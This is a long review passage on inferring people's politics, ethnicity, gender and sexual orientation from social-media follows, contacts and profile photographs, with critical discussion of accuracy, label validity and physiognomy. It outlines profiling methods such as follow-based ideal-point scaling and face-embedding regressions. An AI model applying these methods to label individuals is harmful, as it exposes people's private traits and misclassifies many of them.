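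Barberá first estimated the political positions and popularity of his chosen accounts from a random sample of 10,000 users who each followed at least ten of them. He then used those estimates to place each remaining user separately, which let him process hundreds of thousands of people in parallel. He used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible values for each quantity and so gives every position a margin of error. Many later studies use correspondence analysis, a faster matrix technique that gives similar positions.

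The scale has no natural unit. Adding the same constant to every position, or swapping left and right, would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researcher has to choose the centre, spread and direction. A score of 0.5 in one study is therefore not comparable with 0.5 in another.

The choice of accounts determines what the scale measures. If Barberá had analysed the whole network, the scale might mainly have separated users by musical taste or home city. He therefore chose politicians, think tanks and news outlets with clear political profiles, including some at the extremes. In the United States, where conservatives are mostly Republicans and liberals mostly Democrats, it is hard to tell whether the scale measures ideology or party. He thinks ideology is more likely, partly because his estimates for each state match surveys of ideology better than surveys of party.

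### Checks against party registration

These estimates are easiest to check for politicians, whose votes and parties are public. In the United States and five European countries, Barberá's estimates reproduced conventional measures of legislators' and parties' positions. Briatte and Gallic (2015) applied the same approach to more than 1,000 French politicians, and their results also agreed with existing measures. Still, an estimate for an ordinary user may rest on a handful of follows, compared with thousands of followers for a politician.

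Barberá tested his estimates for ordinary users on people who had stated their politics publicly and on a sample he matched with official party registration records, as a later section explains. For the matched sample, he compared the recorded party with the position he had estimated from follows. He reports that the model classified both groups successfully.

Party registration is better ground truth than an annotator's guess, but Quintana-Mathé and colleagues had it for only 57% of their accounts, because 20 of the 50 states don't provide it, and some of those registered belonged to neither main party. Registration is also a category, while the model places each user on a left-right scale. Registration can therefore show that the model puts Republicans to the right of Democrats, but not that it correctly separates a moderate Republican from a strongly conservative one.

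The test also leaves out people with little interest in politics. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, Barberá's 2015 studies included only users who followed at least three politicians. His 2016 party classifier had the harder task of labeling a random panel of accounts and was right only about half the time.

### Demographic traits from website audiences

Politicians are good markers of political position because their own positions are known. Age and income have no such markers, so a researcher first has to find out which accounts attract which people. Culotta, Ravi and Cutler (2016), in *Predicting Twitter User Demographics using Distant Supervision from Website Traffic Data*, did this without labelling any individual users. They used the company Quantcast's estimates of the make-up of websites' audiences, for example that 50% of a site's visitors have a degree.

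They downloaded Quantcast's figures for 1,532 websites on gender, age, income, education, ethnicity, children and political preference, and found Twitter accounts for 1,066 of them. For each account, they sampled 300 followers and recorded up to 5,000 other accounts that each follower followed. They then calculated the share of sampled followers who followed each of those other accounts.

Suppose the technology site Lifehacker has two followers, A and B. A follows account C, and B follows both C and D. Lifehacker scores 1.0 for C, because both of its followers follow C, and 0.5 for D. After dropping accounts with few followers, the team had a list of 46,649 such scores for each website.

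A linear regression connects the scores to the audience figures:

yₛ ≈ Σₖ bₖxₛₖ

Here yₛ is the percentage of website s's visitors who are, say, male, xₛₖ is the share of its sampled followers who follow account k, and bₖ is the weight the regression gives to account k. With 46,649 weights and only 1,066 websites, many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly, but most would predict poorly for new websites. The team used an elastic net, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero.

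The predictions correlated with Quantcast's figures at 0.73 on average for websites not used to fit the regression. *Predicting the Demographics of Twitter Users from Website Traffic Data*, the same researchers' 2015 version of the study, reported an average correlation of 0.77 across six traits, ranging from 0.55 for the share of visitors aged 35 to 44 to 0.89 for both the male share and the African American share.

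Most of the predictive accounts are unsurprising. ESPN reporters were associated with men, Oprah Winfrey with women, PlayStation with people aged 18 to 24, Fox News with those over 65, and *The Economist* with high incomes. The *Los Angeles Times* and the Lakers were associated with Hispanic users, and technology accounts such as TechCrunch and Bill Gates with Asian users. Culotta and colleagues suggest that the association with Gates arises partly because California has both many Asian Americans and a large technology industry. If so, the model infers ethnicity partly from where people live and work, and it will tend to misjudge an Asian American in Ohio or a white programmer in San Francisco.

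To classify one person, the team added up the weights of the accounts that he or she followed, after putting the weights for each label on a common scale, and chose the label with the highest total. They did the same with the words in people's tweets. The F1 scores were as follows:

| Trait | Followed accounts | Words in tweets | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Ethnicity | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
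| Politics | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Follows predicted politics better than words did, but words were better for gender and ethnicity. The team thinks words did badly on politics partly because the training tweets were written several years after the test tweets. Political vocabulary changes quickly, while Fox News and Barack Obama still attract different people. For comparison, the team also trained ordinary classifiers on the follows of hand-labelled users, which scored 0.66 on gender, 0.68 on ethnicity and 0.83 on politics. Labelling individuals therefore had no consistent advantage.

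The test groups were easier to classify than a random sample of users. All 413 people in the politics test had named their party in their profile, and all lived in Maryland, Virginia or Delaware. People who name their party probably follow more political accounts than most users do. For ethnicity, annotators tried to label 1,000 random profiles and discarded the 230 they could not place. The team then dropped the Asian users because there were only 22. The gender labels came from first names rather than from users' own statements.

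Culotta and colleagues also found that the method was about 90% as accurate with ten accounts, chosen at random from those a person followed, as with 200. Researchers can therefore collect much less data, but a user who hides most of a long list may still reveal nearly as much as one who hides nothing. The team suggested that users worried about privacy hide the whole list.

### Left and right inside X's recommender

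Platforms also analyse follows to decide what to show people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti investigated whether X's system for recommending accounts to follow had learned users' political positions without being designed to.

The researchers could not inspect X's recommendation system, so they recruited volunteers in France to install a browser extension that recorded their "Who to follow" suggestions. Between January 2023 and May 2024, it collected 2,549,008 suggestions made to 682 people. The researchers then studied 26,509 users, made up of the volunteers and the accounts X had suggested to at least two of them.

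X's engineers have published the general design of the recommender. It represents each account as an embedding of 256 numbers, and scores a possible suggestion by multiplying the two accounts' numbers pair by pair and adding up the results. X has not published the embeddings, so the researchers searched for the numbers that best reproduced the suggestions they had recorded and 4.4 million follows among the users they studied.

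The reconstruction was tested on suggestions that were not used to build it. Each test paired an account that X had suggested with a plausible one that X had not. The reconstruction ranked the real suggestion higher 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it is a rough copy of X's system.

They then looked for political information in the embedding. Each direction in its 256-dimensional space is a line along which every user has a position. For each trait, the researchers calculated the direction that best matched the users' known or estimated values. The correlation was 0.887 for left–right position, 0.848 for interest in news, 0.730 for popularity, 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender. The left–right direction was nearly independent of the age and gender directions, so the reconstruction was not simply using age or gender as a stand-in for politics.

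The 0.887 correlation compares two summaries of overlapping data, so it doesn't measure how closely X's system matches what people would say about their own politics. The researchers had left–right positions for only 8,249 of the users (31%), all of whom followed at least three members of parliament. Those positions came from an ideal-point model of who followed which members, which the dataset's creators had calibrated with experts' ratings of the parties. The embedding was also trained partly on follows. Having 256 numbers to fit doesn't by itself explain the correlation. When the researchers shuffled the political positions at random, the best direction reached a correlation of 0.19 only about 1% of the time.

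The other correlations have limits as well. The M3 model estimated the ages and genders, and its mistakes would lower the correlation for gender even if X's system had learned gender perfectly. The people in the study were also unusually prominent. Half had at least 7,987 followers, and about 30% had the verification badge that Twitter used to give mainly to public figures and journalists.

The researchers also tested whether the political information affects recommendations. They removed the left–right direction from the reconstructed embedding, and repeated the process until no direction matched political position better than chance. The reconstructed system then suggested accounts that were more politically varied but posted about much the same topics. This supports their claim that the system uses political information to choose accounts, at least in their reconstruction. Bouchaud and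 Ramaciotti argue that X may be creating political profiles without the consent that EU law requires, which is discussed in the section on law.

### Why most follows say little about politics

Both the ideal-point model and the French study depend on follows of politicians. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues instead studied follows between private individuals and found that party mattered surprisingly little. They matched Twitter accounts to US voter records, which gave them each user's age, sex, home address, and recorded or estimated ethnicity and party. Between September 2020 and January 2021, they collected the lists of accounts these people followed. The network contained 1,051,258 people and 17.5 million follows among them.

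The team built several regressions to predict whether one person followed another and compared them using pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is zero when the predictors don't help. Party alone gave 0.025. Age, sex and ethnicity together gave 0.097, and adding party raised that only to 0.119. Adding a measure of how near the two people lived raised it further, to 0.212.

The study measures nearness by the number of people who live at least as close to the follower as the person followed does. This predicts follows better than distance in kilometres, because far more people live within a kilometre of someone in Manhattan than of someone in rural Montana. Each tenfold increase in that number cut the chance of a follow nearly in half, and living in the same state multiplied it by four. After controlling for the other variables in the model, the study found that sharing a party multiplied the chance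 by only 1.67 for Democrats and 1.47 for Republicans, compared with 3.26 for two African Americans and 2.77 for two Hispanic users.

Geography also explains some of the party effect. Americans often live near people who vote as they do, so those who follow their neighbours will tend to follow members of their own party without trying to. Accounting for where users lived reduced the apparent preference for one's own party by 43% among Democrats and 30% among Republicans.

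Guessing a person's traits from the majority of the people they follow can be very inaccurate, even for users who followed at least ten others in the study's sample. About 83% of men followed mostly men, but only 50% of women followed mostly women, so this rule would miss half the women. Republicans followed, on average, slightly more Democrats than Republicans, mainly because the sample contained more Democrats and they attracted more followers. A better classifier would correct for group size and popularity, as the ideal-point model does.

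The party labels contain errors because the data company that supplied the voter records had estimated most people's party. These errors could make party look less important than it is. The team repeated the analysis with official registration and got similar results, though Republicans then showed a stronger preference for their own party. A smaller sample of survey respondents who had reported their own traits led the team to the same general conclusion.

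### How both findings can be true

The studies cover different kinds of follows. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues excluded organisations, so their network contains no news outlets or party accounts, and most of the people in it are not public figures. They think this difference in who was studied probably explains why their results differ from research showing strong political division online. A Democrat in their data was about 2.5 times as likely to follow any given Democrat as any given Republican, the widest gap between the parties. In the worked example above, which uses invented numbers, a user at −1 was 28 times as likely as one at +1 to follow the left-wing account. Researchers also choose political accounts because the two sides follow them at very different rates.

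The studies also differ in that one measures how well party predicts whom people follow and the other measures how well follows predict party. Someone might follow 300 accounts, mostly friends, musicians and local sports reporters, along with three Republican senators. Party explains very little of that list, but the three senators make it quite likely that the person is a Republican.

Without the senators, there is much less information about a user's politics. According to earlier research that Quintana-Mathé and colleagues cite, most Twitter users follow no politicians or other political elites. The ideal-point model can infer little about these users. In the worked example, a user who followed neither account stayed at 50%, and in the full model, users with few political follows end up near the middle of the scale with a wide margin of error. A researcher who ignores that margin would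 record them as moderates, even though the data contain almost no information about their views.

Leaving them out means that the remaining users are the most partisan. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues found that Democrats who had tweeted about the 2020 election were more likely than other Democrats to follow their own party. Among Republicans, this was true only of those who had posted more than 50 such tweets. A study that infers party from political behaviour therefore tends to overstate how divided ordinary users are.

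The remaining option is to use non-political follows, as Culotta and colleagues did for some of their traits. Nearly everyone follows such accounts, but these follows indicate politics mostly through age, ethnicity and place. A classifier that learns that followers of big-city accounts tend to be Democrats may be right about Chicago on average and still mislabel most Republicans there.

### People who disclose nothing

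The methods described so far need some data from the user, if only a list of follows. But because people tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily), a researcher can also estimate the traits of someone who provides no data, as long as some of that person's contacts are visible and the contacts' traits are known. Hiding one's own list of follows may not hide these connections, because a follow can also appear on the followed account's list of followers.

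The arithmetic is similar to that of the ideal-point model. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and a connection within a group is r times as likely as one between groups. If someone has seven known contacts in one group and three in the other, and the contacts are independent, the odds that the person belongs to the group with seven are r⁷ to r³, or r⁴ to 1. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues found that r is about 1.36 for sex, which gives odds of 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. If r were 3, the odds would be 81 to 1, or a probability of 99%.

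Contacts therefore reveal much more about traits that strongly shape whom people connect with. In the Twitter data, age and, for minorities, ethnicity shaped connections more than sex or party did. But contacts are rarely independent. The formula would give seven colleagues from one office the same weight as seven people who have never met, although the colleagues provide much less evidence.

In *Leaking Privacy and Shadow Profiles in Online Social Networks* (2017), David Garcia tested whether a platform could infer personal traits of people who had never joined. He used archived data from Friendster, an early social network that had since closed. A "shadow profile" is what a platform could work out about a non-user from information its users share, such as the contact lists they upload.

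To check the guesses, he went back to earlier stages of Friendster's growth, treated people who joined later as non-users, and tried to predict their sexual orientation and relationship status from the users who were already there. He then compared his predictions with the profiles those people filled in after joining. The predictions were better than chance. They improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contacts, and the two effects reinforced each other.

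The result means that one person's privacy depends partly on other people's decisions. However, Garcia could check only people who later joined, and they may have resembled their friends on the site more than people who never joined did.

In *Information Flow Reveals Prediction Limits in Online Social Activity* (2019), Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell used more than 30 million tweets from 13,905 users to estimate how well a person's words could be predicted from their own past tweets and from those of the people they mentioned most. The contacts' tweets alone provided about 95% of the predictive accuracy possible in principle. Tweets from eight or nine contacts were about as useful for prediction as the person's own.

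Those figures concern the words people write, so they don't mean that a program could infer someone's ethnicity or party with 95% accuracy. They are also upper limits on what any method could achieve, not results from a working system. They suggest that deleting an account removes less information than its owner might expect, because posts by that person's friends still reveal much of what they would have written about.

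## Political views from faces

The Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski (2021) reported in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* that software can estimate a person's politics from a profile picture alone. Software could therefore make such estimates even for users who follow no politicians and post nothing about politics. Critics saw this as a return to the old practice of reading character from faces, and researchers still disagree about which features of the pictures the software relies on.

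People had tried the same task without software. Rule and Ambady (2010) reported in *Democrats and Republicans Can Be Differentiated from Their Faces* that observers could tell members of the two parties apart. According to a review that Kosinski cites, people shown one liberal and one conservative face identify them correctly only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

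### One million profile pictures

Kosinski used one picture each from 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. A dating website supplied 977,777 of the pictures, along with the users' answers to a question about their politics. The other 108,018 came from American Facebook users who had filled in an online personality questionnaire between 2007 and 2012. His political labels were therefore self-reported, unlike the labels in most studies that infer sex or ethnicity from pictures.

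He found the faces with Face++ and turned each one into an embedding of 2,048 numbers with VGGFace2, a network that other researchers had trained to recognise the same person in different photographs. He then trained a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a two-way outcome, to tell liberals from conservatives using these numbers. He divided the people into 30 groups and scored each group with a regression trained only on the other 29.

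The results are pairwise accuracies, meaning the share of liberal–conservative pairs that the software put in the right order:

| Sample | All pairs | Pairs of the same age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| US dating site | 72% | 68% |
| Canadian dating site | 71% | 68% |
| British dating site | 70% | 65% |
| US Facebook | 73% | 71% |

Older people, men and white people in the US are more likely to be conservative, so the last column compares only people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. This matching lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on average, and Kosinski gives the overall matched figure as 69%. A regression trained on one sample also worked on the others, with an average accuracy of 68%, so the pattern was not limited to one website. Among the Facebook users, photos predicted politics better than a 100-question personality test, which was 66% accurate.

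### What 72% means for one person

Pairwise accuracy is the share of randomly drawn pairs, each with one liberal and one conservative, in which the software gives the conservative the more conservative score. Each comparison relies on there being exactly one of each, which nobody can know when labelling a stranger's profile. Simmons (2021), who interviewed Kosinski for Stanford's business school, wrote that the algorithm could predict a person's ideology 72% of the time. That is an easy mistake to make, but 72% is the pairwise accuracy, so it overstates how well the algorithm labels individuals.

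The accuracy for one person depends on how far apart the two groups' scores lie. Kosinski reports a gap of d = 0.83, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, and liberals and conservatives are equally common, then:

pairwise accuracy = Φ(d/√2) and single-person accuracy = Φ(d/2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 0.83, the software orders 72% of pairs correctly but labels only about 66% of individuals correctly. The matched figure of 69% of pairs corresponds to about 64% of individuals, and guessing would get 50%.

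Both figures also exclude people who were not clearly liberal or conservative. Kosinski dropped about half of the dating site's users, who called themselves centrist, gave another answer such as libertarian, or did not know. He kept Facebook users only if their profile and two questionnaire answers all indicated the same political orientation. A researcher with a random set of profile pictures can't make that selection, and a classifier with two labels would label every centrist liberal or conservative. A later section covers how such false labels affect population results.

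### Photographs taken in a laboratory

A profile picture shows both a person's face and how they chose to present it. To separate the two, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2023), in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images*, analysed photographs of 591 people, mostly in their early twenties, recruited at a private American university. The participants put on black T-shirts, took off their jewellery, shaved any facial hair, pulled back their hair, and removed make-up until a fresh wipe came away clean. They then sat upright, breathed out, relaxed their faces and looked straight at the camera.

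Participants had also answered five questions about how they voted and how liberal or conservative they were, and the team combined the answers into one score. The team subtracted the part of the score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict, then used the faces to predict the remainder. The predictions correlated with the true values at r = .22.

A correlation of 0 means that the predictions are useless, and 1 means that they follow the true values perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance (the differences between people's scores) that the predictions account for, which is about 5% for r = .22. Guessing the average score for everyone would give a typical error of one standard deviation, and using the faces reduced it to 0.976 standard deviations. Assuming bell-shaped scores again, the software would pick out the more liberal of two randomly chosen participants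 about 57% of the time, counting pairs whose views are nearly the same.

Kosinski and colleagues convert the 2021 study's 72% accuracy to r = .38, or about 14% of the variance. The lab result might be lower because lab conditions remove self-presentation, but also because the model had far fewer faces to learn from and the 2021 study excluded political moderates. The team thinks that a larger sample, sharper images and a network built for the task would raise the lab result. They also note that their participants leaned heavily Democratic. Of the 589 who described their party affiliation, 341 were Democrats and 49 were Republicans, so the model had few conservatives to learn from.

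Their abstract reports that human raters did almost as well as the software, at r = .21, but that figure is uncertain. The team showed each of more than 1,000 online workers five of the faces. One worker's rating of a face was almost uncorrelated with the person's politics (r = .02). The correlation rose slowly as more ratings were averaged, reaching .21 with 11 raters, but only 145 faces had that many. With 12 raters and 94 faces it was .16, and with 13 raters and 59 faces it was .02. The team reasonably attributes the drop to the shrinking number of faces, but the peak is unstable for the same reason, with a 95% confidence interval of .05 to .36. People's judgements may share a faint signal, but an individual could not tell someone's politics from one of these photographs.

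The team then applied a regression trained on the white participants to official pictures of 3,401 American, British and Canadian legislators. Its predictions correlated with party at r = .13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance. The correlation was .15 in the US and Canada and .08 in Britain. Legislators are an awkward test because, as the team notes in its introduction, voters on the left and right may prefer different-looking candidates, so politicians' faces could differ even if voters' faces did not. But the regression was trained on people who were not politicians, so its predictions do reflect something that the two groups share.

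### Collars, smiles and camera angles

Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, examined what a neural network uses to predict politics correctly. They used portraits that candidates in Denmark's 2017 municipal elections had given to the public broadcaster, and labelled each candidate left or right by party. The abstract reports 3,323 people, and 3,288 photographs remained after exclusions. They converted the pictures to black and white because red and blue are Danish party colours. They dropped 118 candidates who did not look European, most of whom stood for left-wing parties.

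Separate networks for men and women each labelled 61% of the test pictures correctly. This is the accuracy of classifying one person at a time, so it is comparable to the 66% calculated above, not to Kosinski's 72%. The women's figure has a margin of error of at least six points, because the test set held only 15% of the women, at most about 216 people. On members of the Danish parliament, the networks were 61% accurate for women and 57% for men.

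The network for men had at first reached 65% accuracy. Rasmussen and colleagues drew heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most influence the result, and found that the network was using the men's shirt collars. Cropping the photos more closely removed the collars and lowered accuracy by four points. They warn that the usual cropping, which earlier studies of this kind also used, leaves such traces in the picture. Kosinski cropped to the box that Face++ draws, so some of his 72% accuracy may come from clothing or background.

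Candidates whom the Danish networks rated as more right-wing also tended to look happier (r = .17 for men and .15 for women). Among women, a right-wing rating was weakly correlated with attractiveness, as estimated by another network. Among men, it was not correlated with masculine facial proportions. These are correlations with the networks' output, so they indicate what the networks respond to, and candidates have reasons to smile that other people lack.

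Kosinski had looked for such cues in the Facebook pictures. Head position alone ordered 58% of pairs correctly, expression 57%, and glasses or facial hair 51% to 52%. All of them together reached 59%, far short of the software's 73%. Kosinski writes that better measurements of passing features might explain the whole result, and he does not attribute the other 14 points to the shape of the face. He measured sadness, disgust, anger, surprise and fear but left out happiness, the clearest cue in the Danish pictures.

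Camera angle is harder to rule out. Yilun Wang and Kosinski had earlier used dating-site pictures to separate gay from straight people. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argue that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, so a difference in camera angle looks like a difference in facial structure. The output of a face-recognition network can still reflect pose and expression, although the network should ignore them. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, tested VGG Face, the predecessor of the network in the political study. Using its output, a classifier could tell a smiling face from a neutral one 92% of the time and identify faces turned to the right with no errors.

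The same essay reports a survey of 8,000 Americans that shows how well yes-or-no questions about ordinary things can predict sexual orientation. Knowing whether each woman wore eyeshadow was enough to pick out the lesbian in a pair of women 63% of the time, and six more questions, on topics such as hair length and working outdoors, raised that to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's software had reached 71% from photographs. A similar survey about politics would be cheap and would show how close such questions come to the 72% accuracy without using faces.

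Human judges also do worse when they can't see how people chose to present themselves. In Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, the psychologist Alexander Todorov writes that people guessed strangers' social class correctly 57% of the time from dating pictures and 51.5% from standardised ones.

Kosinski's matching does not remove all demographic cues. He matched people on age, gender and ethnicity as estimated by Face++, whose ethnic categories (white, black, East Asian and Indian) did not include Hispanic. He got similar accuracy, 71%, in a smaller set where people reported their own age and gender and an assistant labelled their ethnicity, so matching errors probably explain little of the accuracy. But he did not match on income, education, religion or region, and any of these might show in a photograph. Photo quality might also reflect some of them,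 and it was not on his list of interpretable features.

The remaining cue is facial shape, for which the laboratory study is the main evidence. Kosinski and colleagues found that, among white participants, liberals tended to have smaller lower faces. Lower-face size alone predicted politics at r = .11, or about 1% of the variance. Skin colour, eye colour and faint traces of expression did not predict politics. The predictions changed most when the team masked areas around the eyes and eyebrows, the bridge of the nose, the groove above the upper lip, and the corners of the mouth. The eyebrow result may partly reflect grooming, because the team describes removing make-up and beards but does not mention plucked or shaped eyebrows.

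Even a real link between face and politics would not mean that politics is inborn. The team suggests three ways the link could arise. How others treat people because of their looks may shape their views. A common cause, such as genes, hormones or family circumstances, may affect both face and views. Habits that go with certain views, such as diet, smoking and how often a person smiles, may also gradually change the face. The study does not test any of these explanations.

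There has still been little independent replication. The Danish study comes closest, but its subjects were candidates for office. The blog elmerdata.ai recently used AI to revisit Rule and Ambady's question with 100 official portraits from Congress. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten points, and because it consists of politicians, it again depends on whom voters choose. The evidence suggests that profile pictures carry a modest political signal, that much of it comes from demographics and self-presentation, and that facial shape may add a little. Kosinski told PsyPost, for *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces*, that much of the signal in profile pictures probably comes from choices made by the person in the photo, and that the laboratory result had surprised him.

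### The charge of physiognomy

Physiognomy is the practice of judging character from the face. The Swiss clergyman Johann Kaspar Lavater popularised it in the eighteenth century. In the nineteenth, the British statistician Francis Galton combined portraits of people charged with crimes into composite faces, in an unsuccessful search for a criminal type. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov argued that machine learning was reviving the practice. They were responding to researchers who claimed in a paper that they could recognise criminals from photographs. Todorov pointed out elsewhere that in the examples those researchers published, the "criminals" wore T-shirts and the others wore suits.

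Part of their argument is that an engineer can easily build a classifier that performs well without knowing what it measures, and that an algorithm can make a prejudice look like an objective finding. Todorov adds, in Chicago Booth's *Why reading faces is dangerous game*, that physiognomists mistake an image of a face for the face itself, although two pictures of the same stranger can create quite different impressions. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, similarly object that the studies of sexual orientation strip the context from a social phenomenon. Political labels also depend on context, and Kosinski himself notes that a self-described liberal in Mississippi might count as a conservative in Massachusetts.

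In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) go further and call for physiognomic AI to be abolished. Their definition is broad enough to include software that infers race or gender from a person's body, so it covers the classifiers that label profile pictures by sex and ethnicity as well as Kosinski's. They argue that better data or fairer training cannot fix such systems, because the mistake is inferring hidden traits from visible features at all.

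Stark and Hutson also describe these technologies as no better at prediction than random number generators. For political views this is wrong, since both Kosinski's software and the Danish networks beat chance on people outside their training data. But their case for abolition does not depend on this claim, because they consider physiognomic AI unjust in principle. A tool with some accuracy may even be more dangerous than one with none, since it is easier to sell.

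Kosinski has given two answers to the charge that are hard to reconcile. In the interview with Simmons, he said that his critics were jumping to conclusions because he had studied images of faces, which also reflect style, affluence and photo quality, and not the biology of faces. That is a fair description of the 2021 result. Yet according to VentureBeat's *Outlandish Stanford facial recognition study claims there are links between facial features*, he suggested in notes published with the paper that testosterone and prenatal exposure to nicotine might connect faces with politics, and argued that some of the physiognomists' claims may have been correct by accident. The laboratory study then set out to isolate stable facial features, which he had told Simmons the earlier paper was not about.

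He is right that physiognomy's discredited history doesn't settle an empirical question. If lower-face size correlates with politics in a larger and more varied sample, calling the finding physiognomy won't refute it. But a correlation that explains 1% of the variance does not support the physiognomists' central claim that an observer could learn a particular person's character by looking.

### Publishing as a warning

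Kosinski presents his research as a warning about privacy. He argues that the software is free and faces are hard to hide. Facebook and LinkedIn profile pictures are public by default, and cameras can record people's faces without their knowledge. He told Simmons that startups had filed patents between 2008 and 2012 on reading intimate traits from faces, so keeping quiet would not protect anyone from people with a financial motive. He admits that a public warning also reaches dictators. Before publishing the study of sexual orientation, he and Wang spent two or three years sharing the results with LGBTQ groups and policymakers.

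The 2021 paper gave attackers little new ability, since anyone competent in statistics could have fed the output of a free network into a regression. But Kosinski's assurance that he did not train an algorithm to predict intimate traits is only half right. He did not train VGGFace2, but he did train the regression that converts its numbers into political labels, and he published the code. He withheld the pictures to protect the people in them, but as VentureBeat pointed out, this also prevents outsiders from checking the work for flaws such as the Danish collars.

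Todorov objects that such papers lend credibility to the people they warn about. In Scientific American, he wrote that a claim to have found real differences in facial structure could encourage repressive governments to apply the method to their citizens. There is some precedent, as VentureBeat reports that Kosinski's earlier work on personality and Facebook activity inspired the creation of the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Physiognomy also has enthusiasts. In 2025 the newsletter thecalipers announced a coming "golden age of physiognomy" in *Deep Physiognomy* and complained that consumer AI apps still would not analyse faces. However, a writer at McGill University describes an app that measured his face and told him he was a "watchful, steady guardian" who resembled Dwight Eisenhower.

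Whether a warning helps depends largely on what its readers come to believe. The useful message of the 2021 study is that an ordinary profile picture can reveal something about a person's politics, and that a company or government might act on it. Kosinski could have conveyed this by saying that the software would mislabel about a third of liberals and conservatives, and that it might be relying on smiles and camera angles. Instead, he opens his abstract by saying that the faces of liberals and conservatives "consistently differ". A police force that believes this may trust the tool too much, and a person it wrongly labels a dissident is still in danger.

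The laboratory study is harder to justify as a warning. Self-chosen pictures already gave better predictions than neutral ones, so the study mainly adds the claim about facial anatomy. Kosinski and colleagues reply that stable features matter for privacy because people can't change them, and this applies to identity photographs and street cameras, where people have less control over how they look. But the correlation of r = .22 came from faces photographed under ideal conditions, and it fell to .13 on official portraits. Government records, such as party registration in many US states, often contain better evidence of a citizen's politics, as do public lists of the accounts people follow.

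The Danish researchers warn people which parts of a picture influence the label so that they can protect themselves. Kosinski doubts this would work for long. He told Simmons that if liberals started wearing cowboy hats, the algorithm would soon learn to disregard the hats. He wants regulation in place before anyone considers training a system specifically for intimate traits. His fiercest critics also want legislation, though Stark and Hutson want it to ban such systems altogether.

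## What the labels mean and whom they get wrong

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, so what "female" or "Hispanic" means in its output depends on who supplied those labels. If annotators labelled photographs by looking at them, the classifier estimates how a person looks to such annotators, whereas if people labelled themselves, it estimates what people with similar faces tend to call themselves. The two estimates agree for most users, but the users for whom they differ are concentrated in particular groups.

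A typical tool for inferring sex from first names looks each name up in a reference list, such as the names of American babies. If 77% of the people called Leslie on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) give this example in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* and argue that such tools measure a cultural consensus about names. The label "woman" then means that the user has a name that mostly women have.

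### One user, several answers

Emma Clarke, an invented user, lives in North Carolina. Her mother is Mexican American and her father is a white American with an English surname. In surveys she ticks both "Hispanic" and "white". When she registered to vote at 18 she ticked only "white", and the voter register still lists her that way. Her profile picture is a selfie with a skin-lightening filter, and strangers who see it take her for white. Colleagues who have heard her speak Spanish to her mother think of her as Hispanic.

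Her self-identified ethnicity is therefore Hispanic and white, her officially recorded ethnicity is white, and her perceived ethnicity depends on who is looking. A surname tool would label her white, as would Face++, which has no Hispanic category.

Whether "white" counts as a mistake depends on the scoring rule. Lockhart and colleagues marked a label correct if it matched any ethnicity the person had chosen, but wrong if it specified "non-Hispanic" and the person had chosen Hispanic. Under that rule, "white" is correct for Emma, who chose both white and Hispanic, but "non-Hispanic white" is wrong, although both labels come from the same surname.

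The race given in official voter records is also either self-reported or estimated. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested name tools against North Carolina's voter file because it is one of the few that hold voters' own answers about race, though those answers may be years old. In many other states, the listed race is a data company's estimate, often based on surname and address, which makes it poor ground truth for a name tool.

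### Matching the trait to the question

Perceived ethnicity is the right quantity for studying how others treat a user. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of testing whether academic journals treat authors with East Asian names differently from authors with British ones. Reviewers who discriminate this way react to the name, so a label inferred from the name is appropriate. The same holds for abuse in replies to a post, or for the follower counts that Messias and colleagues compared. If strangers decide whether to follow Emma partly by looking at her picture, the relevant measure is their impression of her rather than her survey answer.

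Even then, a classifier supplies the impressions the researcher needs only if it agrees with the relevant people. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) accepts annotators' judgements as ground truth for questions of perception and criticises studies that use them for anything else. Annotators may also disagree with each other. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, collected about 82,000 ratings of political images from 5,575 US adults and found that people's reactions to the same image varied with their political and social identities. She treats the labelling of faces by sex or ethnicity as reliable because annotators agree much more on factual questions than on evaluations. But agreement shows only that annotators share an impression, so three who all call Emma white are agreeing about how she looks in a filtered photograph.

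Perceived ethnicity is the wrong measure for studying how members of a group vote. A researcher who wants to know how Hispanic Americans vote needs to include everyone who considers themselves Hispanic, even if others don't perceive them that way. The users whom software labels Hispanic are mostly those with Spanish surnames or a certain appearance, and they may differ politically from the Hispanic users it misses.

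Lockhart and colleagues found that the software recognised Black scholars as Black more often if a parent had a PhD than if their parents had not been to college. A sample of scholars labelled Black would therefore come from more educated families than Black scholars in general. The pattern was reversed among Indian scholars, so a single correction for parents' education would make the error worse for one of the two groups.

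Self-identified traits are the right ones for post-stratification because most census categories come from people's answers about themselves. Recorded traits are best when the record itself is the subject, as in a study of which registered Republicans voted.

### Two labels for gender

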